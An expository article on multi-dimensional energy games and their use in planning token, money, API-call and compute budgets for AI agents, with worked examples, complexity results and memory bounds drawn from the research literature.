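# Multi-dimensional energy games and the resource budgets of AI agents

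## Energy games and the budgets of an AI agent

An energy game is a two-player game on a finite graph in which every move adds to or draws on one or more stores of resources. One player wins if no store ever falls below zero, whatever the other player does. Computer scientists devised such games to design controllers for machines that run on limited fuel, battery charge or stock. The same mathematics fits an AI agent, which is a program, built around a language model, that works through a task in many steps. Each step can use up several resources at once, including tokens (the word fragments by which providers meter a model's input and output), money, and calls to outside services through their programming interfaces (APIs). The agent's owner wants it to stay within its budget for every resource.

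In June 2026, after overrunning its AI budget earlier in the year, Uber was limiting every employee to $1,500 a month in token spending on each AI coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison thought the overrun unsurprising, because a budget set in 2025 could hardly have foreseen the demand for tools that only became good that November. The overrun was therefore more a bad forecast than a case of software spending out of control. Still, Uber's limits work like an energy game, because each tool has its own account, spending on one doesn't affect another, and no account may go below zero.

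A budget cap stops an agent when it reaches the limit. Solving an energy game shows whether the agent has a strategy that never reaches the limit, and how large a starting budget that strategy requires.

### The game, defined

The agent is the player who protects the budgets, and the environment is the other player. Apart from these names, the definition below follows *Fixed-Dimensional Energy Games Are in Pseudo-Polynomial Time* (Jurdziński, Lazić and Schmitz, 2015).

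The board is a finite directed graph. Its nodes are the positions, and each position belongs to either the agent or the environment. Each arrow is a possible move and carries a *weight*, a vector of integers with one entry per resource, positive for a gain and negative for a loss. The number of resources, d, is the *dimension*. For an agent that must track tokens, cents and API calls, d is 3, and a move of weight (−4000, −6, −1) is one API call that uses 4,000 tokens and costs six cents. The agent owns the positions where the program decides something, such as which model to use, whether to retry, or when to stop. The environment owns the positions where something outside the program determines the outcome, such as how long the answer is, whether the service times out, or what the user asks next.

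A *play* starts at some position. The player who owns the current position picks one of its outgoing moves, which leads to the next position, and this repeats forever. Every position therefore needs at least one outgoing move. *Games on Graphs*, the textbook by Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues (2023), treats this requirement as a technical convenience. It doesn't rule out tasks that finish, because a finished task can be a position whose only move loops back to itself with weight zero. Both players see everything that has happened so far. A *strategy* is a rule that fixes a player's next move from that history, so a starting position and one strategy for each player determine exactly one play.

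The agent begins with an *initial credit* b, a vector of d non-negative whole numbers. If the first n moves of the play have weights w₁, …, wₙ, the *level* after those moves is

b + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ.

The agent wins the play if no entry of this vector is negative for any n. It loses as soon as an entry drops below zero, even if the next move would bring it back to zero or above.

Two different questions follow. In the *given-credit problem* somebody has stated b, and the question is whether

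there is a strategy σ of the agent such that, for every strategy τ of the environment and every n, the level stays at or above zero.

In the *unknown-credit problem* b is open too, and the question is whether

there are a credit b and a strategy σ such that, for every τ and every n, the level stays at or above zero.

The order of these phrases matters for reading any guarantee from the game. The agent commits to its credit and strategy first. The strategy can react to what the environment has done, but the same strategy has to survive everything the environment might do. Letting the agent choose σ after learning τ would not change which games it can win. *Generalized Mean-payoff and Energy Games* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2010) notes that these games are *determined*, meaning that if the agent has no winning strategy, the environment has a single strategy that beats every σ.

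Considering fewer environment strategies τ, on the other hand, can change the answer. Chatterjee and colleagues give an example with two resources and a graph of three positions, where the environment chooses the move from the middle position. If it goes left, the agent loses two units of the first resource and the level never changes again. If it goes right, the agent must return to the middle by trading one unit of the first resource for one of the second, weight (−1, 1), or the reverse, weight (1, −1). Suppose the agent starts with (2, 0). If the environment always goes left, the level falls to (0, 0) and stays there. If it always goes right, the agent can alternate the two trades and keep both resources from falling below zero. But the environment wins if it goes right first and then left, because the agent's only possible trade is (−1, 1), which leaves it at (1, 1) when it needs two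 units of the first resource. A budget that is enough whenever the environment always makes the same choice can therefore fail when the environment varies its choice.

Starting with (2, 1) or (3, 0), the agent can win this game whatever the opponent does. It can also win with more credit, because it can follow the same strategy and no level is ever lower. The *winning set*, meaning all pairs of a position and a level from which the agent can win, can therefore be described by its lower edge, the *minimal credits*. These are the winning levels that stop winning if any one resource is lowered. At the middle position of this graph, the minimal credits are exactly (2, 1) and (3, 0), and neither is better than the other.

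### One resource

The theory is much simpler with a single resource. In an example with invented figures, an agent charges customers a fee to answer their questions and pays for the models it calls, and money is the only resource counted.

| Position | Owner | Move | Weight | Next position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | agent | call the small model | −1 | Small |
| Start | agent | call the large model | −3 | Large |
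| Small | environment | customer pays | +2 | Start |
| Small | environment | customer refuses to pay | 0 | Start |
| Large | environment | customer pays in full | +5 | Start |
| Large | environment | customer gets a discount | +3 | Start |

A cycle from Start through the small model changes the agent's credit by +1 or −1, and the environment picks which. A cycle through the large model changes it by +2 or 0. An agent that always calls the small model loses no matter how much credit it starts with, because the environment can pick −1 every time. An agent that always calls the large model wins if it starts with 3. An agent that starts with 2 cannot win with any strategy, because it has too little credit to call the large model, and the environment can reduce its credit to 0 in two calls to the small one.

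"Always call the large model" is a *memoryless* strategy, meaning that it depends only on the current position and not on the history or the level. Once the agent fixes such a strategy, only the environment has choices left, and whether any credit is enough depends on the cycles the environment can reach. If it can reach a cycle with negative total weight, it can repeat that cycle, lowering the level by at least one unit each time, until any credit runs out. If every cycle it can reach has total weight zero or more, any stretch of play splits into complete cycles, which don't lower the level overall, and a leftover path that visits no position twice. On a graph with N positions, that path has at most N − 1 moves, so if no move lowers the level by more than W, a credit of (N − 1) × W is always enough. In the example, that bound is 6, twice what the agent needs.

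With one resource, a memoryless strategy is always enough for the agent. For each position v from which the agent can win, let c(v) be the least credit that suffices there. In the example, c(Start) is 3, c(Large) is 0 and c(Small) is 3. Suppose the agent is at v with exactly c(v). It has a winning strategy, and the first move of that strategy, with weight w, leads to a position v′ from which it can still win, so c(v) + w is at least c(v′). If the agent starts with enough credit to win and makes that same move every time it comes to v, its level never falls below c of its current position. The environment's moves can't bring it below that either, because c at the environment's positions is high enough to cover any move the environment makes. Since c is never negative, the level is never negative. The argument requires each position to have a single least credit, which can fail with two resources,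 as in the earlier graph with (2, 1) and (3, 0).

Cycles also connect energy games to the older *mean-payoff games*, which are played on the same kind of graph but judged by the long-run average weight per move. The running total may fall to any level along the way. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski proved in 1979 that both players have optimal memoryless strategies in these games. *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* (Dorfman and Zwick, 2026) explains that when both players use such strategies, the play follows a path into one cycle and repeats it forever, so the average for the whole play is the average on that cycle. This average is at least zero exactly when the weights on the cycle sum to at least zero. With one resource, the agent can therefore win the energy game from *some* initial credit exactly when it can keep the long-run average at or above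 zero.

The correspondence guarantees only that some starting budget is enough. In the example, always calling the large model gives an average of at least zero whether the agent starts with 3 or with 2, but with 2 it is overdrawn after its first move. An owner who looked only at the long-run average would miss this. With several resources the correspondence is weaker still. Chatterjee and colleagues proved that it holds for strategies with finite memory, and that some mean-payoff games can be won only with infinite memory.

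### Where the idea came from

Arindam Chakrabarti, Luca de Alfaro, Thomas Henzinger and Mariëlle Stoelinga introduced the one-resource game in a 2003 paper on what they called resource interfaces. They wanted each software component to come with a description of the resources it needs, so that an algorithm could check whether several components together would exceed the supply. In 2008 Patricia Bouyer and colleagues studied the problem for systems that run forever, and showed that the one-resource game and the mean-payoff game translate efficiently into each other.

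Two groups extended energy games to several resources in 2010. Chatterjee and colleagues were interested in automatically designing systems with conflicting goals, such as quick responses and low power use, and studied the unknown-credit problem. Tomáš Brázdil, Petr Jančar and Antonín Kučera started from vector addition systems with states, a model of computation in which a finite graph updates several counters that must not go negative. Their methods also covered the given-credit problem, which an owner with a fixed budget faces. Both groups had to build new tools because solving the game for each resource separately does not solve it for all of them together.

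### How computer scientists grade difficulty

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no questions by how the work of answering them grows with the length of the input. The class P contains the questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of that length. NP contains those for which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. coNP is the same with "no" in place of "yes". EXPTIME allows time 2^p, where p is a polynomial in the input length, and 2EXPTIME allows 2^(2^p). A question is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and every other question in the class translates into it in polynomial time, so it is one of the hardest in the class. A question is *undecidable* if no algorithm answers every instance correctly, however long it runs.

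These grades don't all carry the same certainty. Nobody has proved that P ≠ NP, although Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that on 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart that researchers have regarded since the late 1970s as a warm-up. A polynomial algorithm for a coNP-complete question would therefore be a major surprise, but it hasn't been ruled out. A question complete for EXPTIME or 2EXPTIME, by contrast, provably has no polynomial algorithm.

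With one resource (d = 1), the unknown-credit problem is in both NP and coNP. It is in NP because a memoryless strategy for the agent is a short proof of "yes", which can be checked by deleting the agent's other moves and confirming that no negative cycle is reachable. It is in coNP because a memoryless strategy for the environment proves "no" in the same way. Whether the problem is in P was open for decades. *The complexity of mean payoff games on graphs* (Zwick and Paterson, 1996) gave only a *pseudo-polynomial* algorithm for mean-payoff games, meaning that its running time is polynomial in the size of the graph and the numerical values of the weights, not in their number of digits. An action that uses 1,000,000 tokens has a weight of only seven digits, but it enters the running time as a million. An engineer can therefore get an answer much sooner by counting in thousands of tokens, and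 the answer is still safe if token use is rounded up and gains are rounded down.

In March 2026, Ohlmann (2026) wrote in *A symmetric recursive algorithm for mean-payoff games* that decades of effort had produced no deterministic algorithm faster than exponential. Later that year, Dorfman and Zwick added a note to their paper about a new algorithm from OpenAI that solves mean-payoff games in quasi-polynomial time, where the exponent grows very slowly with the input instead of staying fixed. In late November, Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, listed a polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information, which are similar turn-based games with chance moves added. Zwick and Paterson had already shown how to translate mean-payoff games into simple stochastic games in polynomial time. By a short inference, these last two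 results imply that the unknown-credit problem for one resource is in P.

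## What changes when several resources must last at once

In an invented example, an agent holds money and prepaid API calls, and we write its level as (money, calls). The game has one position and two moves, both of which lead back to that position. Selling a report earns one unit of money and uses one call, so its weight is (+1, −1). Buying calls costs one unit of money and adds two calls, so its weight is (−1, +2). The environment has no choices yet.

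An agent that only sells eventually runs out of calls, and one that only buys eventually runs out of money, whatever credit it starts with. With one resource a memoryless strategy is always enough, but here the only two memoryless strategies both fail. The agent can keep going by alternating, since one sale and one purchase add up to (0, +1). If it starts from (0, 1) and sells first, the level goes to (1, 0), (0, 2), (1, 1), (0, 3) and so on, and neither resource ever drops below zero. From (1, 0) the agent does the same but buys first. From (0, 0) either move takes a resource below zero, so the minimal credits are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

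Solving the game separately for each resource gives "always sell" for money and "always buy" for calls. Each answer is right for its resource, but the agent can't follow both. It can find a compromise in this example, but with different numbers it might not.

### Two price surges

Suppose the price of calls now varies. When the agent decides to buy, play moves to a position that the environment owns, without changing either resource. The environment then picks either the normal price, (−1, +2), or a surge price, (−2, +3).

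The agent wins this game exactly when its initial money and calls add up to at least 2. A sale leaves this total unchanged, and a purchase raises it by one at either price. With a total of 2 or more, the agent can sell until it has no calls left. It then has at least two units of money, enough for a purchase even in a surge, and starts again with a larger total. With a total of 1, it has at most one unit of money before its first purchase. It must eventually buy because its calls run out, and a surge at that moment takes its money to −1. The minimal initial credits are therefore (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2).

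Now suppose the surge price is (−2, +1), so a single call costs two units of money. Money alone would still last if the agent only sold, and calls alone would last if it only bought, since even a surge purchase adds a call. But no amount of credit is enough to make both last.

The environment wins by charging the surge price every time. A sale still leaves the total unchanged, but each purchase now lowers it by one. The agent has to keep buying because selling uses up its calls, so the total eventually falls below zero. At least one of the two resources is then negative.

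Scoring the resources also shows how long a budget can last against this environment. If each unit of money counts as 2 points and each call as 3, a sale changes the score by 2 − 3 = −1 and a surge purchase changes it by −4 + 3 = −1. A starting level of (10, 10) is worth 50 points, so it allows at most 50 actions, whatever their order.

### Compute as a third resource

Go back to the normal price, with no surges, and let every sale and every purchase also use one unit of compute. The agent can rent more compute for money. With levels written as (money, calls, compute), the moves are:

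| Move | Weight |
|---|---|
| Sell a report | (+1, −1, −1) |
| Buy calls | (−1, +2, −1) |
| Rent compute | (−1, 0, +k) |

If one unit of money rents three units of compute (k = 3), the agent can go on forever. Two sales, one purchase and one rental together leave every resource unchanged. Starting from (1, 1, 0), the agent can rent, sell, buy and sell, which takes it through (0, 1, 3), (1, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 1) and back to (1, 1, 0).

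With k = 2, the agent can't keep going forever from any credit. Suppose s sales, p purchases and r rentals together lowered no resource. Then p + r ≤ s for money, s ≤ 2p for calls, and s + p ≤ 2r for compute. The conditions on money and compute give s + p ≤ 2(s − p), so 3p ≤ s. Since s is also at most 2p, p must be 0, and then s and r must be 0 too. The scoring trick also works here. If a unit of money is worth 9 points, a call 6 and a unit of compute 4, each of the three moves lowers the total by exactly one point. A credit of (10, 10, 10) is worth 190 points, so it lasts for at most 190 actions.

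The k = 2 case is awkward because any two of the resources can last if one ignores the third. Alternating between selling and buying sustains money and calls, alternating between selling and renting sustains money and compute, and alternating between buying and renting sustains calls and compute. An owner who checked the budgets only in pairs would therefore find nothing wrong.

An extra resource can also represent a duty. In a plain energy game, an agent can win by idling if idling uses no resources. *Strategy Synthesis for Multi-Dimensional Quantitative Objectives* (Chatterjee, Randour and Raskin, 2012) shows how to turn requirements such as "deliver a report again and again" into additional resources. In the simplest case, the new resource loses one unit at every step without a delivery and gains a fixed, large amount at each delivery. To keep this resource from falling below zero, the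 agent must keep delivering. The gain must be large enough to give the agent time to rebuild its other budgets between deliveries, and the paper gives a bound that always suffices.

### The geometry of cycles

On a graph where only the agent makes choices, some starting credit is enough exactly when the agent can reach a closed walk whose total weight is zero or more in every resource. A closed walk is a route that ends where it began and may visit positions more than once. Velner, Chatterjee and colleagues (2012) prove this result in *The Complexity of Multi-Mean-Payoff and Multi-Energy Games*.

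If there is such a walk, the agent uses some of its resources to reach it and then repeats it forever. The other direction uses *Dickson's lemma*: in any endless sequence of vectors of non-negative whole numbers, some later vector is at least as large in every entry as some earlier one. In a play that the agent wins, this must happen at two visits to the same position, because there are only finitely many positions. The play between those visits is the closed walk.

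With two resources, each cycle's weight can be drawn as an arrow from the origin, with money on the horizontal axis and calls on the vertical axis. A sale points down and to the right, and a normal purchase points up and to the left. The angle between them, measured through the upper right, is about 162 degrees. Because this is less than 180, mixing the two moves in the right proportion can produce any direction in the upper right quarter, where neither resource falls. The bad surge purchase, (−2, +1), points less steeply upward, which widens the angle to about 198 degrees. Every mix of it with sales then lies below a downward-sloping line through the origin, where at least one resource falls.

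That line contains the changes that don't affect the earlier score, which gives 2 points for money and 3 for calls. For a game with a single position and no opponent, linear algebra guarantees that exactly one of these exists, for any number of resources: a mix of moves that lowers no resource, or a set of non-negative point values that makes every move lose points. Either one gives an engineer a short proof of whether the resources can last.

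When the environment also makes choices, it influences which arrows are available. With a surge price of (−2, +3), the agent has a good mix if prices are always normal, and also if they are always at the surge level, where two sales and one purchase give (0, +1). If the surge price changes to (−2, +1), the mix for normal prices still works, but the one for surge prices does not.

### When switching is what costs

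The closed-walk condition includes the resources used in moving between cycles, which can determine who wins the game. Jurdziński and colleagues give an example with two positions, both owned by the agent. In the running example's terms, the agent can buy calls in one workspace for one unit of money each, with weight (−1, +1), and sell reports in the other, with weight (+1, −1). Going to the other workspace and back uses one unit of each resource, (−1, −1).

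The agent loses from every starting credit, even with no opponent. One purchase and one sale cancel exactly, so the agent would break even if it could switch between the two loops without loss. But each round trip between them lowers the total of money and calls by two, and nothing ever raises it. If the agent keeps switching, the total falls without limit. If it stops switching, it stays on one loop for the rest of the play and drains one resource.

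A better exchange rate would let the agent keep running indefinitely. If each purchase brought in two calls, the agent could make two purchases and three sales per round trip, with no net change in any resource. Doing more work per visit makes up for the resources used in switching if the loops leave a surplus, but not if they only break even.

Repeating each loop more times before crossing over improves the long-run average, which is enough to win a mean-payoff game but not this one. Jurdziński and colleagues let the agent work in stages: in stage m it repeats one loop m times, crosses over, repeats the other loop m times and returns. After 100 stages it has made 10,300 moves and lost 100 units of each resource, an average loss of less than 0.01 per move. The average loss tends to zero as the stages grow longer, so the agent wins the mean-payoff game even though both resources keep running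 down. A spending dashboard that showed only averages would therefore show steady improvement while both budgets shrank.

No single set of point values proves that the agent loses here. With equal values neither loop loses points, and with any other values one of the loops gains points. *Perfect Half Space Games* (Colcombet, Jurdziński and colleagues, 2017) adds a tie-break, which the opponent may change as play moves around the graph. In this example, the total of money and calls counts first, and the tie-break is money in the buying workspace and calls in the selling one. An agent that settles in one workspace loses on that workspace's tie-break. If the agent keeps switching forever, the tie-breaks conflict, so only the total counts, and it falls.

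All changes that lower the total fill one side of a line, and the tie-break adds half of the line. Together they form a "perfect" half-space, which gives the method its name. In *Multi-Energy Games*, Schmitz (2019) summarizes the idea as an opponent who wins by announcing the half-space into which the levels will escape.

### How much the players must remember

In the first version of the running example, the agent only needs to remember whether it last sold or bought. More generally, Velner and colleagues prove that if the agent can win at all, it can win with finite memory. They follow a winning strategy through every possible response of the environment and cut off each branch as soon as play returns to a position with at least as much of every resource as on some earlier visit. From there the agent can repeat what it did after the earlier visit. Every endless branch reaches such a point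 by Dickson's lemma, and each position has finitely many moves, so the remaining tree of instructions is finite.

The memory an agent needs is finite but can be large. Chatterjee, Randour and Raskin prove that exponential memory always suffices and is sometimes necessary. To show that it can be necessary, they use games in which the resources come in pairs. Each round, the environment goes through all the pairs and moves one unit between the two resources in each, choosing the direction. The agent then does the same. If it starts with one unit of every resource, the agent can win by reversing each of the environment's moves, which requires remembering one bit per pair. That takes 1,024 memory states for 20 resources and more than a million for 40. With fewer states, the agent responds identically to two different sequences of moves by the environment. In one of those cases it doubles a loss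 instead of undoing it, and the environment can exploit this until the agent runs out of a resource, however much it started with.

These numbers apply to a controller that sees only positions, so they are less worrying for an agent that can read its own balances. After the environment's shifts, each pair stands at (2, 0) or (0, 2), so the agent can see what to reverse. Reading the balances is enough in every energy game, because whether the agent can still win depends only on the position and the level. At each step, it can pick a move that keeps it in the winning set. The rule for picking that move may be complicated, but it needs no record of the past.

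Having to repeat a task indefinitely can bring back the need for memory even when there is only one resource. *Energy Parity Games (2010)* reports that combining such a duty with an energy constraint can require exponential memory, even without an opponent. For example, an agent might earn one unit of energy per step and repeatedly have to do a job that uses 1,000 units. A controller that can't read the balance has to count to 1,000 between jobs, and each extra digit in the job's energy requirement multiplies the count by ten.

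An agent can't replace memory with random choices. Suppose the agent in the first version sells or buys with equal probability. With ten calls left, there is a 1 in 2,048 chance that its next eleven choices are all sales, which would overdraw its calls. More credit makes such a run rarer but never rules it out. Chatterjee, Randour and Raskin note that randomness doesn't help with energy objectives in general, because one bad run is enough to lose.

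The environment can use a simpler strategy than the agent. If no credit is enough for the agent, the environment has a memoryless strategy that defeats every credit, as "always charge the surge price" does above. Velner and colleagues explain this by adding credits together. Suppose the environment has two options at some position. The agent can win with one credit if the environment always takes the first option, and with another if it always takes the second. With the sum of the two credits, the agent can treat the play as two separate games and use one credit for each, however the environment mixes its options. So if the environment can defeat every credit by mixing its options, it can also do so by always choosing the same one.

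For one stated credit, though, an environment that mixes its choices can defeat an agent that would survive each choice made constantly. In the earlier game where the agent fails from (2, 0), it needs (2, 0) if the environment always goes left, and (1, 0) or (0, 1) if it always goes right. Adding the credits for the two cases gives (3, 0) or (2, 1), which are exactly the minimal credits of the full game. The sum is always safe but sometimes more than the agent needs. With the surge price of (−2, +3), the credits for constant normal prices and constant surges add up to a total of 3, but a total of 2 is enough.

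If an owner tests the agent against every environment that always behaves the same way at each position, and the agent has a winning response to each, then a sufficient budget exists, though it may be larger than any it needed in the tests.

### Minimal credits as trade-offs

*Solving Parity Games on Integer Vectors (2013)* points out that, by Dickson's lemma, each position has only finitely many minimal credits. An owner can choose a starting budget from among them.

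Even a graph with two positions can have many minimal credits. If a surge purchase has weight (−N, +(N+1)), with N at least 2, the agent wins exactly when money plus calls is at least N, by the same argument as before. That gives N + 1 minimal credits, one for every way of splitting N units between the two accounts, so there are 1,001 when N = 1,000.

The compute example with k = 3 has five minimal starting budgets: (2, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 2), (0, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 3). A single figure for "total budget" could not express which shortages the agent can make up for. An agent with two units of money needs nothing else, because it can rent compute and then buy calls. If it has no money, it needs both calls and compute to make its first sale. Even a million calls are useless if it has no money and no compute, because every move would overdraw some resource.

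The best item on the menu depends on what the resources cost the owner, which may differ from the prices the agent faces inside the game. If a unit of money costs the owner $1.00, a prepaid call 40 cents and a unit of compute 30 cents, then (2, 0, 0) costs $2.00, while (0, 2, 1) costs $1.10 and is the cheapest of the five. As long as every resource has a positive price, the cheapest winning budget is always one of the minimal credits, because any other winning budget contains something the owner could leave out. For a larger graph, the solver computes the menu.

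## Budgets that only fall, budgets that refill and budgets with a ceiling

The agent that sells reports and buys calls can go on forever because it can earn back everything it spends. Most agents also have resources they can't earn back, and the model represents this in its weights.

A token budget for a single task is an *allotment*. No move adds to it, so its entry in every weight is zero or negative. Money is a *balance*, which some moves raise and others lower. An API rate limit is a *quota*. If a provider allows 60 calls a minute, the agent regains calls by waiting, but it never has more than 60 because unused calls don't carry over. The model therefore needs a move for waiting. If the task has a deadline, waiting also uses up minutes, which are an allotment. A monthly spending limit like Uber's is a quota too, provided that unspent money lapses.

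The definition of an energy game fits balances best. The owner of an allotment has to ask a different question, and a quota needs an extra rule.

### When a resource can only fall

If every move uses at least one token, an agent with b tokens can make at most b moves. For example, if each model call uses at least 500 tokens, a budget of 200,000 tokens allows at most 400 calls. Since a play goes on forever, the agent runs out of tokens and loses every play, whatever its credit and however much money it earns.

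An agent whose budget only falls will eventually run out unless it reaches a position where it can stay without using anything, such as a finished task. The useful question is therefore whether it can finish, or stop without using more, before the budget runs out.

In the *reachability version* of the game, the owner marks some positions as targets. The agent wins a play if it reaches a target after finitely many moves and no resource falls below zero on the way. What happens afterwards doesn't count. If the agent never reaches a target, it loses, even if no resource ever falls below zero.

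An agent that waits forever for a reply from a dead service, using no tokens, wins the original game but loses this one. The two versions have the same winner if every move uses tokens except a loop at each target, because the agent can then avoid running out of tokens only by reaching a target.

*Reachability Games with Relaxed Energy Constraints* (Hélouët, Markey and Raha, 2019) shows that with one resource, the two versions can be translated into each other even without a token budget. To turn a game about lasting forever into one about reaching a target, it raises every weight by a tiny amount and lets the agent leave for the target after any move by using a large amount of energy. An agent that could last forever in the old game slowly gains energy in the new one until it has enough to leave. For a given credit, both versions are in NP and coNP.

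The unknown-credit problem becomes easy in the reachability version, with any number of resources. If the agent can force its way to a target, it can do so without visiting any position twice. With N positions and losses of at most W, the one-resource bound of (N − 1) × W is therefore enough for each resource. An owner can ignore the weights when asking whether *some* budget suffices, but finding the smallest sufficient budget is hard.

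### A task with three steps

In an invented example, an agent has to complete three steps in order. Each attempt at a step uses three units of money and one call with an expensive model, or one unit of money and three calls with a cheap one. The environment then accepts or rejects the attempt, but it can reject only one attempt in the whole task. If it does, the agent must repeat that step, using either model.

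In the worst case the agent makes four attempts. If k of them use the dear model, the cost in (money, calls) is

(3k + (4 − k), k + 3(4 − k)) = (4 + 2k, 12 − 2k).

Letting k run from 0 to 4 gives the minimal winning budgets (4, 12), (6, 10), (8, 8), (10, 6) and (12, 4). Each is enough because the agent can plan four attempts in advance and stop after three if the environment rejects nothing. An environment that uses its rejection forces four attempts, so any winning budget must cover at least one of these five.

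A budget of (9, 7) fails, although it has the same total as (10, 6). Nine units of money pay for at most two expensive attempts out of four, but with only seven calls the agent needs at least three. Whichever plan it follows, it ends up one unit short of one resource with one unit of the other to spare. In the earlier game with price surges of (−2, +3), any split of the required total was enough because the agent could trade one resource for the other, which it can't do in this task.

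The budget (8, 8) suffices only because the agent may switch models for the retry. If it had to repeat a rejected attempt on the same model, the environment could always force three attempts on one model, which would use nine units of one resource. If the agent used the same model for the first two steps, the environment could reject the second attempt. If it used a different model for each, the environment could wait and reject the third. The minimal budgets under this rule are (4, 12), (8, 10), (10, 8) and (12, 4). An agent that uses only one model still needs a total of 16 units, but one that mixes them needs 18.

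If the environment can reject any number of attempts, no budget is enough. Each attempt lowers the total of money and calls by four, so a total of 100 allows 25 attempts, and the environment can reject them all.

The owner could let the agent give up by adding a free move from each step to a second target. But then a budget of (0, 0) is enough to win, because the agent can give up before its first attempt, without doing any work. It is more useful to let the agent give up only after more than r rejections. It must then be able to make n = 3 + r attempts, and the minimal budgets are (n + 2k, 3n − 2k) for k from 0 to n. Each additional rejection the agent must withstand adds four units to the total. If stopping also requires resources, such as one call to save the partial work, the agent must keep that call in reserve, and it loses if it uses its last call on another attempt.

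### What is known about finishing within a budget

In *Multi-weighted Reachability Games and Their Application to Permissiveness*, Brihaye and Goeminne (2023) study the case where every resource is an allotment. They prove that if the agent can reach the target within a given budget, it can do so in at most as many moves as the graph has positions, whatever the environment does. Because moves can only use up resources, the agent gains nothing by returning to an earlier position and can skip the detour.

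This limit on the length of play keeps the given-credit problem fairly manageable. Brihaye and Goeminne show that it is complete for PSPACE, the class of questions that an algorithm can answer using polynomial memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP and lies inside EXPTIME. Jurdziński and colleagues show that the given-credit problem is 2EXPTIME-complete for an agent that has to last forever.

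The problem is PSPACE-hard even with two resources. The proof uses a game in which the players take turns deciding which numbers on a list to include, and the agent wants the included numbers to add up to exactly T. Two budgets can enforce an exact total if the included numbers are deducted from one and the omitted numbers from the other. This hardness depends on the numbers being large, though. For a fixed number of resources, Brihaye and Goeminne compute all the minimal budgets in pseudo-polynomial time. If the number of resources can grow, their algorithm takes exponential time.

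They also give a small example of why the agent must keep track of what it has spent. The environment first makes the agent spend either (4, 2) or (2, 4). Later the agent chooses which of the same two pairs to spend, and the rest of the route uses (2, 2). With a budget of (8, 8), the agent can always finish by choosing the pair the environment didn't choose. If it fixes its choice in advance, it may spend (10, 6) or (6, 10).

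An owner can avoid these trade-offs by ranking the resources, so that calls matter only when two outcomes cost the same amount of money. Brihaye and Goeminne show that there is then a single best value, that an algorithm can find it in polynomial time, and that a memoryless strategy achieves it. But the ranking doesn't protect the lower-ranked budgets. Using 3 units of money and 1000 calls counts as better than using 4 units and 12 calls, so an agent that promises to do at least as well as the second outcome can make any number of calls if it saves a unit of money.

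*Process Equivalence Problems as Energy Games* (Bisping, 2023) introduced games with *declining* energies to compare how programs behave. The games check two processes against all the common definitions of equivalent behavior at once. One player tries to build a formula that distinguishes the processes, and its energy limits what kind of formula it can build. A follow-up, *Linear-Time--Branching-Time Spectroscopy Accounting for Silent Steps* (2023), uses eight resources. No move in these games can raise a resource's level, but a move can cut one resource down to the level of another.

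*Galois Energy Games* (Lemke and Bisping, 2025) also allows gains. Its example is a researcher who has to serve a guest ten shots of espresso and can carry only as many shots as he has cups. The normal route back from the coffee machine takes two units of time. A shortcut leads past the head of department, who will either delay him by one unit or take a full cup, and he can't control which. The minimal budgets of cups and time are (1, 20), (2, 10), (3, 6), (4, 4), (5, 2) and (10, 1). On the normal route he needs his cups but doesn't use them up, much as an agent needs a rented machine for each job it runs in parallel.

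Their algorithm works backwards from the targets to find the minimal budgets for every position. For d resources, N positions and a largest cost of W, they give a bound on its running time that grows like d · W^(3d−3) · N^(3d), compared with d⁴ · W^(4d) · N^(4d+1) for Brihaye and Goeminne's method. With three resources, the part that depends on the graph and the costs falls from W¹²N¹³ to W⁶N⁹, though doubling the number of positions still multiplies the new bound by 512. Lemke and Bisping also report that an implementation for graphics processors, which so far handles only declining games, tends to run 10 to 20 times faster than the ordinary one.

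For resources that can also rise, the preprint of their paper gives a similar bound, but its proof has a gap. It assumes that no minimal budget needs more than N × W of any resource. This fails in a game with two positions where finishing a task costs W units of money and the agent can turn W calls into one unit of money as often as it likes. An agent that starts without money needs W² calls. If W is 1,000, that is a million calls, while the assumption allows only 2,000. The algorithm still finds the right budgets in such a game, but the bound on its running time is unproved when resources can rise.

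### Ceilings

A limit on how much of a resource the agent can hold comes in two forms. Under a *strict* upper bound, the agent loses as soon as a level exceeds the ceiling. Under a *weak* upper bound, the surplus disappears and play continues, so a move of weight w takes a level ℓ to

min(ceiling, ℓ + w).

As before, the agent loses if its budget becomes negative. A strict bound suits storage that must not overflow, such as a disk or a queue of unanswered requests. A weak bound suits API rate limits, because each new minute restores the agent's quota to its maximum but never above it.

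In *Energy Games in Multiweighted Automata*, Fahrenberg, Juhl and colleagues illustrate the strict kind with a robotic lawn mower. Its battery holds four units and its grass container three. Driving to the lawn and mowing takes two units of battery, and the environment decides whether this adds one or two units of grass. Emptying one unit of grass takes one unit of battery. The charger always delivers four units, so charging a battery that isn't empty breaks it. If the battery and container both start empty, the mower can run forever by charging only when the battery is empty and mowing only when it has at least two units of battery and at most one of grass.

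With one unit of battery and no grass, however, the mower loses, because charging would break the battery, there is no grass to empty, and mowing takes more battery than the mower has. So an extra unit of a resource can turn a win into a loss, which never happens in a game without strict ceilings. A list of minimal credits therefore no longer describes the winning set.

Fahrenberg and colleagues handle each ceiling by adding a second resource that measures the room left below it. Whenever the battery gains a unit, the room loses one. Keeping the battery at or below four then means keeping the room at or above zero, so the game becomes an ordinary energy game with twice as many resources.

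The type of bound can decide who wins the game. Fahrenberg and colleagues show that if the container holds only two units of grass, the mower loses whatever the size of its battery. If the charger instead stopped when the battery was full, which would make the battery's bound weak, the mower could recharge before every move and win with a battery of four and a container of two.

The three-step task shows how a weak bound affects a budget. The agent can again retry on either model, but the provider now allows four calls a minute. The agent starts with all four, and waiting for the next minute restores its calls to four. One minute's quota covers four attempts on the expensive model, or one on each model, but not two on the cheap one. The minimal budgets, written as (money, minutes of waiting), are (12, 0), (8, 1), (6, 2) and (4, 3).

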